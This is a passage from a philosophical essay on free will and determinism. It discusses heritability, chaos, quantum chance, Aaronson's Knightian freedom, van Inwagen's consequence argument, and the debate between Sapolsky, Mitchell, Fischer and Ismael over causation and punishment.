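Turkheimer could avoid this by treating the last column as an estimate. A discovery would then show that there had been less freedom than people thought, without removing any. This is close to Harden's position, and it is a reasonable way to treat an upper limit. But Morris points out that Turkheimer and Waldron, in their review of sibling studies, accepted that something in the environment must cause the unexplained differences. If causes reduce freedom and every difference has causes, complete knowledge would bring the estimate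 down to zero.

The only way to keep the figure above zero is to say that causes reduce freedom only when somebody knows about them. Morris calls this "epistemic libertarianism" and finds hints of it in Turkheimer's remark that people without an identical twin can never know their genetic constraints. He replies with the case of three identical brothers, raised apart, who discovered one another at 19. They learned something about how their genes had influenced them, but the discovery did not make their first 19 years any less free.

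Turkheimer has not answered these objections in the published exchange. Visscher, who wrote a commentary on Morris's articles, reports that the journal hoped for a response from Turkheimer or Harden and that both declined. Turkheimer comes closest to a defence in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, which does not mention Morris. There he calls the failure to find the effects of particular genes and experiences "a bulwark against determinism", and doubts that people would want to live in a world where scientists could predict how they turn out.

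He also says in the interview that it is an illusion that the parts into which twin studies divide variation correspond to causal processes. That is a good reason to distrust his 2011 proposal, because if no single process corresponds to the nonshared part, agency doesn't either. His worry about a world of successful prediction is easier to defend, but it concerns what scientists might do with their knowledge.

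### Chaos

A chaotic system can be unpredictable and still be determined. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies that anyone has free will, argues in *Determined* (2023) that people who look for freedom in chaotic systems confuse being unpredictable with being undetermined. For example, the rule 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly, gives the same sequence every time it starts from exactly the same number. A forecaster who measures that number slightly wrong will soon make bad predictions, even though the starting number determines the whole sequence.

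Harden compares identical twins to two drops of water in the film *Jurassic Park* that run down a hand by different routes. Morris replies that nobody thinks the drops have agency. The limits on computing that Lloyd and Wolfram describe don't show that people are free either, since they concern how much work a predictor must do.

Chaos could even reduce a person's control. A man whose decisions were chaotic might take or refuse a job because of a slight draught in the room. We would normally want his choice to depend on the salary and the work instead.

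### Chance

Real randomness would make the first step succeed, because earlier causes would leave some actions open. It is uncertain whether this randomness affects human behaviour. Neurons depend on channels that open and close apparently at random, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes in the essay discussed below, says nobody knows how much of this comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary jostling of molecules. Sapolsky doubts that quantum-scale events could influence behaviour, because they would mostly cancel out. He adds that if they did, they would make behaviour random rather than free.

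Suppose a woman finds a wallet and is inclined to return it, but a random event in her brain decides whether she does. If someone could rewind the world to that moment 100 times, she would return the wallet in about 90 runs and keep it in about 10. Her character, memories and reasons are the same in every run up to the random event. So nothing about her explains why she returns the wallet in one run and keeps it in another, and it is hard to see how she controls which happens. The writer Sam Harris, whom Morris quotes, says that if a random release of chemicals in his brain made him want a second cup of coffee, the decision ought to surprise even him.

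The philosopher Robert Kane replies that in a few hard decisions, a person is trying to do two incompatible things at once and has their own reasons for both. If the woman wants the money and also wants to be honest, then whichever she does, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do. Either action does seem to be hers, because she had reasons for it and was trying to do it. But both of these would still be true if an earlier cause had settled the matter.

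Another reply comes from two-stage models, which go back to the American psychologist William James. In these models, chance affects which options occur to a person, who then selects among them. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell defends a view of this kind.

Suppose a man has a fixed ranking of ten restaurants. Each evening three of them come to mind at random, and he goes to the one he likes best. He ends up at his favourite on 30 per cent of evenings. He goes to one of his top five about 92 per cent of the time, because he misses them only when all three restaurants that come to mind are from the bottom five, which is true of 10 of the 120 possible sets of three. If he picked a restaurant at random, the figures would be 10 and 50 per cent. Someone who knew his tastes perfectly would still often be wrong about where he would eat, yet his choices plainly reflect what he wants.

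Two-stage models therefore show that randomness and control can exist together in one decision, but not that randomness adds control. The man's control comes from how he selects a restaurant, which in this example follows a fixed rule. If three restaurants came to mind by a deterministic process that merely looked random, he would eat in the same kinds of places and have just as much control over the choice. An incompatibilist may still prefer real chance because it leaves more than one future open, but must then explain why chance events that the man doesn't control should make him freer.

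### Unpredictability without odds

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), agrees that this kind of chance does not provide free will. Physicists can calculate the exact probability that a radioactive nucleus will decay within the next hour, and nobody thinks the nucleus is free. He imagines a robot that makes decisions using random numbers from radioactive decay. If engineers replaced the decay source with a program that only imitates randomness, it would be absurd to say that the robot had lost its free will.

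Aaronson thinks a different sort of uncertainty might matter. In the 1920s the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can put a number on from uncertainty that they can't. Almost everyone would agree that a stock market index has a 50 per cent chance of ending in an even digit three weeks from now. People don't agree on the chance that humans will make contact with aliens within 500 years. Someone facing this second kind of uncertainty might give only a range, such as a probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

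Aaronson says a person would have "Knightian freedom" if no outside observer, using any technology that physics allows, could work out even the probabilities of their choices without destroying the person. He calls this "freedom" rather than "free will". He thinks it is probably necessary for free will, but it does not show that an action was the person's own.

For Knightian freedom to exist, physics and the brain would have to meet some demanding conditions:

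1. Some microscopic quantum states must date back to the beginning of the universe, with no law or earlier process that gives the odds of their being one way or another. Aaronson calls them "freebits".
2. A freebit must reach a brain without first passing through anything large enough for a predictor to measure. If the uncertainty about a beam of light comes from drift in the laser that made it, for example, a predictor can simply examine the laser.
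3. The brain must amplify the freebit until it affects a decision, and must do so fairly quickly. The freebit must not have other large effects that a predictor could read instead.

The first condition needs quantum physics because of the No-Cloning Theorem, which shows that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A predictor could read an ordinary hidden fact about a brain without disturbing it, but might be unable to learn a freebit's state without changing it. Chaos has a role in the third condition because one photon might disturb a few molecules near a channel in a neuron, which might make that neuron fire and then others.

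Aaronson's best candidate for a carrier of freebits is the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. It reaches everyone on the Earth's surface. But he sees two problems with it. Something would have had to carry the freebits through the first 380,000 years, when the universe was hot and dense, and a miner deep underground, shielded from this light, would apparently lose his freedom until he returned to the surface. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture, and offers it as a model that physicists and neuroscientists could one day rule out, for instance by showing that every quantum state that affects a brain can be traced to something measurable.

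Even if the model is right, it is unclear how a freebit would help the woman with the wallet. If a photon from the early universe tips her towards honesty, she has no more control over the photon than over a decaying nucleus, and the lack of odds doesn't change that. Drawing on Hoefer, Aaronson suggests, very speculatively, that because the laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, we could regard her choice as explaining the photon's earlier state, rather than the reverse. That would give her a kind of control, but the control would come from the direction of explanation. The absence of odds would only stop a predictor from learning her choice in advance.

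### Predictable and free

Being predictable doesn't make a person unfree either. Suppose a man leaves his wallet at a friend's house and is certain that she will return it with the money inside. When she does, he doesn't conclude that she had no choice. He could predict her honesty because he knows what she cares about. Aaronson makes the related point that if people were completely unpredictable, nobody could say that anyone had a stable personality.

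| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Seems free | An honest friend returns a wallet | A student chooses between two good universities |
| Seems unfree | A prisoner stays in a locked cell | A patient has a sudden seizure |

The friend and the prisoner are equally predictable, but they differ in what would change their behaviour. The friend would keep the wallet for another week if its owner asked her to, whereas the prisoner would stay in the cell whatever he wanted or heard. Similarly, new information could change the student's decision about courses but would not stop the patient's seizure.

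Aaronson thinks that how unsettling a prediction is depends on details such as its accuracy, how far ahead it is made and how important the decision is. Years ago he wrote a simple program that asked people to press either of two keys in any order they liked, and tried to guess the next key from their earlier patterns. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. In a brain-scanning experiment that he cites, researchers predicted which of two buttons people would press four or more seconds ahead, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Neither result seems very threatening. A machine that predicted important decisions a day ahead, and was right 99 per cent of the time, would be more so. It could seal its predictions in envelopes that people opened only after they had acted, so that nobody could defy them.

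Aaronson thinks such envelopes would radically change people's view of themselves. They probably would, but much of the shock might depend on how the machine made its predictions. A machine that predicted the honest friend by working through her reasons would show that she acts on them, but she would have cause to worry if it used only the temperature of the room.

### What unpredictability protects

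People have practical reasons to want to be hard to predict, even if it doesn't make them free. One is to avoid manipulation. Metanexus' *Free Will* describes the revulsion people feel on learning that someone has shaped their wishes, as the engineers of society do in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. A manipulator needs to know how a person would respond to each action the manipulator might take, so people are harder to manipulate when their responses are harder to predict.

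Being unpredictable protects individuals from outside influence better than it protects crowds. Suppose an advertisement raises the share of people who buy a product from 2 to 3 per cent. The advertiser can't tell who will buy it, and the advertisement makes no difference to 99 people in 100. Shown to a million people, it still brings in 10,000 extra buyers. Political campaigns can work the same way without predicting anybody's vote.

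Unpredictability is also an argument against acting on forecasts of what people might do. Morris criticises the criminologist Adrian Raine for using the causes of crime to support locking up people who have never committed one. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime next year, and a system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 4,995 people who would not commit such a crime, more than 98 per cent of everyone it flags. Better forecasts would weaken this argument for protecting people's rights, but most people would object to punishing someone for a crime they had not committed even if the forecast were perfect.

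Fatalism is a similar case. It is useful to tell a girl with a low polygenic score for education that she has no good reason to give up on school, because people with the same score end up with very different amounts of schooling. But even a more accurate score would not make giving up sensible if people who do well at school do so partly by working. Her effort would still be one of the causes of her result, even if someone could predict that she would make it.

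## Can a person be free if every choice has earlier causes?

A girl who works hard at school helps to cause her own results whether or not determinism is true, and incompatibilists can accept that. But they worry that if determinism is true, earlier events had already settled that she would make the effort, so she may never have had a real choice between working and giving up.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers usually understand free will as the control over their actions that people need to deserve praise or blame. They disagree about what this control requires. Some think a person must have been able to act differently, and the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that nobody has that ability if determinism is true. Others care more about whether the person was the real source of the action, and Sapolsky argues that, because of biology, nobody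 ever is.

### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen published the best-known argument for incompatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before they were born. Nobody has any choice about the laws or the distant past, so nobody has any choice about what follows from them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives a formal version. Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P any true statement, such as "Darwin proposed to Emma on 11 November 1838". □ means a statement is logically necessary, and N means a statement is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it.

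1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism says.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)). Nobody has a choice about a logical necessity.
4. N H. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from steps 3 and 4.
6. N L. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N P. This follows from steps 5 and 6.

So Darwin had no choice about proposing. Steps 5 and 7 rely on a rule van Inwagen called Beta. If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about the fact that life on Earth would end if it did, then nobody has a choice about life ending that way.

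Beta is false, although it sounds obvious. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson, 2017) gives a counterexample by the philosopher Erik Carlson. Suppose a woman could toss a coin but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "nobody tosses the coin". She has no choice about p, because she can't make the coin land heads. She has no choice about "if p then q" either, because it would be false only if she tossed the coin and it landed tails, and she can't make that happen. Beta implies that she therefore has no choice about q, but she does, because she can toss the coin.

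Van Inwagen repaired the argument by changing the meaning of N. On the new definition, a truth is "untouchable" if nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* be false. The coin is no longer a problem, because it might land heads if the woman tossed it, so p is not untouchable. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proves that the repaired argument is logically valid, given a few standard principles about "if" statements. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, most obviously step 4 or step 6.

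### Could Darwin have kept quiet?

The American philosopher David Lewis, a compatibilist, thought the argument makes an ordinary ability look like a magical one. If determinism is true and Darwin had kept quiet on 11 November, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different. An incompatibilist concludes that Darwin was able to keep quiet only if he had the power to change the past or the laws, which is absurd.

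Lewis replied that Darwin would have needed no such thing. If Darwin had kept quiet, the past would have been the same until just before his decision, when a tiny event, perhaps in his brain, would have violated the actual laws of nature. His silence itself would not have broken any law, because the violation would already have happened. So Darwin could have kept quiet, which would have required slightly different laws, without being able to break a law.

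Gustafsson thinks this draws the distinction in the wrong place. The distant past seems fixed because it is past, not because it is distant, so we should hold everything fixed up to the moment of the act. Then no law could be broken before the act, and Darwin's silence would itself break a law. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen defends the similar principle that we are free only to add to the actual past.

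A compatibilist can deny that principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the direction of causation can explain why the past seems fixed, because our choices cause only later events. It doesn't follow that we can only do what fits the exact past we had. A pianist who is reading a newspaper is able to play a waltz, and we say so without asking whether the state of her brain a second ago was compatible with her playing.

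Van Inwagen can answer that when she is deciding whether to play, she assumes that both options are open from where she is now. People do seem to think like this when they deliberate. The consequence argument therefore doesn't refute compatibilism. But it shows that compatibilists who believe in the ability to do otherwise must accept that, in a deterministic world, people are able to do things they would have done only if the past or the laws had been at least slightly different.

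### Tracing one choice back

Sapolsky's argument in *Determined* is less abstract. He asks for a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on its biological past, and says that nobody can find one. Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, answers his critics in the philosophy journal *Teorema* by tracing a customer's order for chocolate ice cream back through its possible causes:

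| Time before the order | What might have shaped it |
|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes | The shop smells of chocolate, or the vanilla looks mouldy |
| Hours or days | After a bad day, stress hormones make the customer less willing to risk a new flavour |
| Years | The customer shares a religion with the people who make the chocolate ice cream |
| Childhood and the womb | The frontal cortex, which helps with self-control, developed so that the customer can't keep to a diet |
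| Conception | Genes affect the taste receptors on the customer's tongue |
| Centuries | The customer's ancestors kept dairy animals, so their culture thinks of milk as food for adults |

Sapolsky accepts that the customer consciously chose chocolate, knew what would happen and acted without coercion. But he argues that the customer did not choose to become someone who would want chocolate at that moment. He quotes the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's saying that a man can do what he wants but cannot want what he wants.

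Sapolsky's *Determined* illustrates determinism with a graduate and the person emptying the bins at the graduation ceremony. Sapolsky says that if the two swapped genes, womb, childhood and everything else outside their control, they would also swap places. This is a good way to picture determinism, but it is not evidence for it, because only someone who already believes that a person's history fixes everything will be sure of the result.

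Sapolsky's evidence is mostly statistical, showing that each cause makes some choices more likely. Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, replies that nobody disputes this, but he denies that all these influences together leave only one possible choice. The forecasts of births and school grades can't settle the matter, because their errors could come from unmeasured causes as easily as from chance. Sapolsky thinks so many causes are now known that the burden of proof has shifted to his opponents, who should show where free will fits in. That is a reasonable challenge to someone who believes in an uncaused will, but not to a compatibilist, who thinks a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it.

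In the same article, Sapolsky says the future was not already determined just after the Big Bang, because chaos makes it impossible to predict. This confuses unpredictable with undetermined, a mistake he criticises in *Determined*.

His argument doesn't depend on the whole history of the universe, though, and he doesn't think chance would make anyone free. Philosophers put the problem as a dilemma. If earlier events cause a choice, the person is not its ultimate source, and if nothing causes it, it is an accident. Some incompatibilists reply that a person, as opposed to any event in the person's brain, can start a chain of causes without being caused to do so. Many philosophers doubt that this makes sense. Without such a power, nobody could be the ultimate source of their choices, whether or not determinism is true.

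### Is the bar too high?

Sapolsky writes in his book that free will can exist only if earlier factors outside a person's control have no influence at all on their neurons. Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, reply that this is the wrong standard, and Mele, a philosopher, calls such standards "absurdly high". Everybody already knows that things outside our control influence us, they write, and most people still believe in free will.

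They tested this by giving 197 American adults five short scenarios and asking whether the person in each one had free will.

| What influenced the person | Had free will | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Taste in films that they don't fully control | 92.4% | 4.6% |
| A gene that makes people 5% more likely to finish college | 79.2% | 9.1% |
| Neurons that let them see colours | 73.1% | 16.2% |
| An advertisement for holidays in Hawaii | 87.3% | 7.1% |
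| A drug and brain implant that made a decision irresistible | 17.8% | 76.6% |

The survey is good evidence that ordinary English speakers don't use "free will" in Sapolsky's sense, but it is weaker evidence about determinism. The first four influences are partial, and a gene that raises someone's chance of graduating by 5 per cent leaves plenty of room for other causes. Only the drug completely determines the decision, but that case also involves scientists secretly controlling an honest man. The answers don't show which of those two features made people deny that he was free.

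Sapolsky replies that intuitions are a poor test, because they change with the wording of a question and from one century to the next. Many people in the seventeenth century, for example, thought slavery was acceptable. This is a fair warning about moral judgements, but it applies less to the meaning of a phrase, which depends on how people use it. The philosopher Mark Balaguer gives a simpler test in *Sapolsky Freedom and Libertarian Freedom*. Someone can say that things they learned from their mother influenced a decision they made of their own free will. If free will required no such influences, that sentence would contradict itself, and it clearly doesn't.

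### Acting for reasons

Compatibilists also need to say what freedom is. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer, in his review of *Determined* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, says a key part is responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, a person acts freely if the process that leads to the action is their own and lets them recognise and respond to reasons for doing something else.

The friend who returned the wallet passes this test, while the patient having a seizure fails it, and that difference would remain if determinism were true. Fischer objects that Sapolsky argues for determinism throughout his book but never explains why determinism would remove this capacity.

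Fischer doesn't think responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. He belongs to a tradition that began with an example the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones is deciding how to act, and a powerful being called Black is watching. If Jones were about to decide against Black's wishes, Black would take control of his brain. But Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do exactly what Black wants, and Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible, although Black would have stopped him from doing anything else.

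One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Black could take away Jones's ability to decide otherwise but never does, so Jones still has it. In the same way, a person can still leave a room if a guard could lock the door but doesn't. Defenders of Frankfurt have since made the story more complicated, and the argument continues. Van Inwagen, in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), still holds that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion, which may be an earlier one. For example, a drunk driver may have been unable to avoid a crash but able to refuse the drinks.

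### Nobody chose their character

Sapolsky replies to views like Fischer's that nobody chose the character their reasons come from. The friend returns the wallet because she is honest, and upbringing, genes and luck made her honest. If she worked at becoming more honest, something must have made her the sort of person who does that.

Sapolsky extends this to self-control with an experiment on pigeons by the psychologist George Ainslie. A pigeon could peck a lever to get a little food at once, or wait and get more. About 95 per cent of the pigeons pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that switched off the first one, forcing the pigeon to wait for the larger reward. Only 30 per cent of the pigeons learned to use it. People do similar things. One recovering alcoholic can sit in a bar with a glass of soda water, another knows he has to stay out of bars, and a third avoids any street that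 has one. Sapolsky accepts that all three are managing their own weaknesses, but thinks circumstances decided which of them would be able to.

Mitchell calls the argument circular, because its conclusion that people have no control now rests on the premise that they never had any before. He says children learn self-control from others and then take charge of it as they grow up, practising it like any other skill. Sapolsky replies that it is just as circular to say we are free now because we freely chose to become who we are.

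A person's chain of choices has to start somewhere, and it starts in infancy, when they control almost nothing. But people can develop abilities they once lacked. Someone who can't swim can learn to, and her ability is then real. If free will is a capacity to understand and act on reasons, people can acquire it gradually without having chosen to have it.

Some of the problem remains. The swimmer had lessons and a pool nearby, and others didn't. If luck made one person less honest or self-controlled than another, it is still fair to ask whether that person deserves to suffer for wrongs the other avoided. This argument is about what people deserve, and someone could accept it while believing that both people act freely.

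### Mitchell: the organism as a cause

Mitchell's *Free Agents* (2023) and his reply to Sapolsky offer a different defence. His position has four parts:

1. Physics does not fix a single future. Some events in matter, including events in the brain, are undetermined, so a given state of the brain could lead to more than one action.
2. Living things evolved to control what they do. Even simple organisms take in information, predict and act, because those that did so survived.
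3. How an organism is organised constrains its parts, so that out of everything they could do, they tend to do what serves the organism's goals.
4. Humans can also think about their own reasons, change their minds and shape their characters over time.

In *Was Samuel Johnson a Robot?*, a joint review of the two books, Makari (2024) calls Mitchell a compatibilist. The label is misleading, because Mitchell begins by rejecting determinism. He does think free will is compatible with choices having earlier causes, and he calls the idea of acting free from any prior cause incoherent.

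He rejects reductive models of behaviour because, in his view, we can't understand what the parts do without considering the whole person. A pattern of brain activity affects behaviour because of what it means to the animal, such as "predator" or "promise", and slightly different patterns with the same meaning have the same effect. The brain is wired this way because the wiring helped the animal's ancestors, or the animal itself earlier in its life, to act well. He takes the same approach to the genome, which he sees as constraining development without listing its steps.

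Mitchell finds it odd that Sapolsky accepts randomness at the smallest scale, yet holds that a person in a given situation will always do one particular thing. Mitchell says that if the parts behave randomly, only some higher-level constraint could make the outcome certain. Sapolsky would then need the kind of control by the whole over its parts that he seems to want to deny.

He also argues that no brain could contain a fixed response to every situation, because there are too many possible situations. He compares a person to a judge, who has to weigh the facts because the law and all past cases don't determine the exact sentence. Sapolsky replies that brains deal with this variety by sorting it into categories, and that nobody chooses their categories. For example, a police officer with an unconscious bias against some group will pick out its members in a crowd without deciding to.

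The example of the judge shows that deciding takes work, but not that more than one decision was possible. A chess program works out each move as the position arises, without storing a reply to every position, and it can still be completely deterministic. Neurons are noisy, but so are electronic components, and engineers design computers so that the same calculation nearly always gives the same answer. Whether the noise in neurons leaves a person's important decisions open therefore depends on how brains work.

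### Do the parts already do all the causing?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the most serious objection to causation by wholes. Applied to a woman who walks to a friend's house because she promised to visit, it goes like this:

1. The movement of her legs is a physical event, and the physical state of her nerves and muscles is enough to cause it.
2. Her wish to keep the promise is either part of that physical state or something extra.
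3. If it is something extra, it has nothing left to do.
4. If it is part of the physical state, the parts do all the causing.

Mitchell's indeterminism seems to help with step 1, because the earlier physical state may not be enough to cause the movement. But physics would still fix the odds. Suppose her nerves have a 30 per cent chance of starting the walk in one brain state, and wanting to keep her promise raises it to 90 per cent. If the wish is part of her physical state, then she was in a different state, and the physical odds for that state are 90 per cent. If the wish is something beyond her physical state, then physics gives the wrong odds for her neurons. Careful enough measurements of brains could in principle show this discrepancy, but nobody has found one.

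A better answer is to reject step 4. The cause of an event is usually whatever made the difference to it. If the woman had not wanted to keep her promise, she would have stayed at home, but if she had still wanted to keep it and a few thousand of her neurons had fired slightly differently, she would have gone anyway. So her wish explains the visit better than the exact pattern of firing, even if the wish was nothing more than some pattern of firing that day.

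This supports much of what Mitchell says. Her reasons did cause her to go, and a list of what each neuron did wouldn't explain why slightly different activity would have had the same result. But it doesn't show that the whole has any effect beyond what its parts do, and the same argument would hold in a deterministic world. Reasons can be real causes without indeterminism, so Mitchell needs another argument that an open future makes people freer.

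### Ismael: laws that don't push

Jenann Ismael, who described the box with two bulbs, defends free will without denying determinism. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) explains the argument of her book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016). We feel pushes and pulls from infancy, and she thinks we wrongly imagine the laws of nature pushing us in the same way. Determinism is a logical relation between descriptions of the world at different times and doesn't involve force.

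Earman's definition of determinism helps to show what she means. It works in both directions of time, so the state of the world when Darwin proposed, together with the laws of nature, also fixes the state of the world a century earlier. Nobody would say that his proposal forced the earlier events to happen. The fact that the earlier state and the laws fix his proposal therefore doesn't by itself mean that they forced it.

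An incompatibilist can accept this, because van Inwagen's argument doesn't depend on force, only on the premises that we have no choice about the past or the laws of nature. Ismael therefore also questions the premise about the laws. She sees them as regularities in what happens, including our actions, rather than "iron rails" that fix our fate in advance.

Gustafsson shows that if the laws only summarise events, it is easy to deny that they are untouchable in van Inwagen's revised sense, because until history is over they might turn out differently whatever we do. But Gustafsson also builds a valid version of the argument from a weaker premise, that nobody can act so that the laws *would* be different. To deny this while holding the past fixed, we have to say that Darwin could have kept quiet even if everything about him up to that moment had been the same. His silence would have broken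 the actual laws. It would also look like luck, since nothing in his character or thinking would explain it.

Ismael could avoid that result by letting the past vary, as Lewis did. A compatibilist who does this can say that Darwin would have kept quiet if he had cared more about his books and less about companionship, and that this is the kind of ability that matters.

Ismael's positive account is easier to accept. A moth flies towards a lamp because light directly affects how it steers. A person who sees a lamp may walk towards it, ignore it or switch it off to save money, depending on their memories, plans and beliefs. Ismael calls a system like this self-governing, because it uses a picture of itself and the world to decide what to do, so its surroundings don't control it directly. Earlier causes still made the person, but they affect the lamp through the person's deliberation. We can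 therefore still call the person the source of the action, just as we call a spring the source of a river even though its water came from rain.

Sapolsky could repeat that nobody chose their own memories and plans. Ismael's argument doesn't rebut this, because it is about control over action rather than moral responsibility.

### Blame and punishment

Sapolsky concludes from his argument that hating a person for what they have done makes no more sense than hating a virus for infecting lungs. He points out that people once blamed those with epilepsy and stopped when they learned its causes. He expects the same to happen with crime, as science finds the causes of everything else people do.

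Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. We excuse people for what they do during an epileptic seizure because the seizure bypasses their ability to reason, not simply because it has a cause. The causes of an ordinary fraud, by contrast, include the fraudster's own planning. Knowing more about the causes of behaviour should therefore excuse some people and not others. Fischer agrees that a terrible childhood can reduce how much blame a person deserves, and says that anyone who assigns blame should be humble about their own luck.

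Sapolsky favours replacing punishment with something like quarantine, an idea that the philosopher Derk Pereboom has developed. People with a dangerous infection don't deserve to lose their liberty, but a society may isolate them for as long as they are a threat. On this model, it may do the same with dangerous offenders, but it should treat them well and never make them suffer on the grounds that they deserve it.

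Sapolsky admires how Norway treats Anders Breivik, who murdered 69 people at a summer camp in 2011. Breivik received the longest possible sentence, 21 years, which judges can extend if he is still dangerous. He has a three-room living space with a treadmill and a games console. One survivor said that he should go free after 21 years if he is no longer a danger. Fischer asks why anyone who accepts Sapolsky's argument should make him wait that long. If Breivik, or even Hitler, had sincerely reformed after a year, the quarantine model would give no reason to keep him locked up.

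Makari raises the opposite problem. If detention is only for protection, there seems to be no reason to wait for a crime. The two approaches give different answers in exactly these cases:

| | Desert | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| A murderer who is no longer dangerous | Keep in prison until the sentence ends | Release |
| A dangerous person who has committed no crime | Leave free | Detain, if the danger is great enough |

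A defender of quarantine can add limits, such as requiring very strong evidence of danger. But better forecasts of violence would weaken that protection, while they would not weaken a rule based on what people deserve.

The argument that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is also incomplete. Showing that a man acted for his own reasons shows that the act was his, but not that his suffering for it would be good. Fischer defends proportionate and humane punishment as a middle way between quarantine and revenge. This is compatible with much of what Sapolsky wants, including decent prisons and attention to the causes of crime.

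### What evidence could change

| | What free will takes | Possible if determinism is true? | Do people have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | Being able to act otherwise, given the actual past and laws | No | Yes |
| Sapolsky | Actions that don't come from a history outside the person's control | No | No |
| Fischer | Acting from a process that responds to reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell | An organism acting for its own reasons, with more than one action open | No | Yes |
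| Ismael | Governing oneself through deliberation | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement over what "free will" means is partly about words, and surveys can show how people use them. A better survey than the one by Vonasch and colleagues would describe a world in which earlier causes completely determine each choice, without any sinister scientists. But Sapolsky could accept any result and still say that the freedom people have in mind would not justify blaming them.

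Physicists may find out whether quantum events are truly random, and neuroscientists may find out whether such events ever tip a decision. Balaguer thinks that free will would exist in decisions where the options seem equally good and nothing hidden tips the balance. He accepts that hidden causes may tip most decisions, while Sapolsky thinks that they tip all of them. Sapolsky says that a single decision without such causes would prove free will. This is a surprising concession, since he also says that randomness can't make anyone free, and it isn't clear that finding such a decision would change his mind.

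Experiments on the timing of brain activity are less relevant than their fame suggests. In the best known, by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, brain activity seemed to signal a simple movement before the person was aware of deciding to make it. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* reports that newer studies suggest researchers had misinterpreted this kind of evidence. Even if they hadn't, the results would not surprise a compatibilist, who expects decisions to have earlier causes in the brain. Evidence that conscious reasoning never affects what people do would threaten compatibilism much more, because Fischer and Ismael both rely on deliberation making a difference.

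Evidence could also count against the strong form of causation by wholes, in which an organism makes its parts behave differently from what physics would predict. This claim becomes less likely each time researchers explain more of a neuron's behaviour from its chemistry and inputs. The weaker claim, that reasons explain actions better than lists of neurons do, depends on what makes a good explanation, so more data about neurons would not settle it.

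Evidence helps least in deciding what people deserve. Research can show whether humane prisons reduce reoffending, or whether a particular defendant was able to control his temper, and those findings matter a great deal to how a court should treat him. But they don't establish whether a man who could have controlled his temper, and didn't, deserves to be worse off for it.
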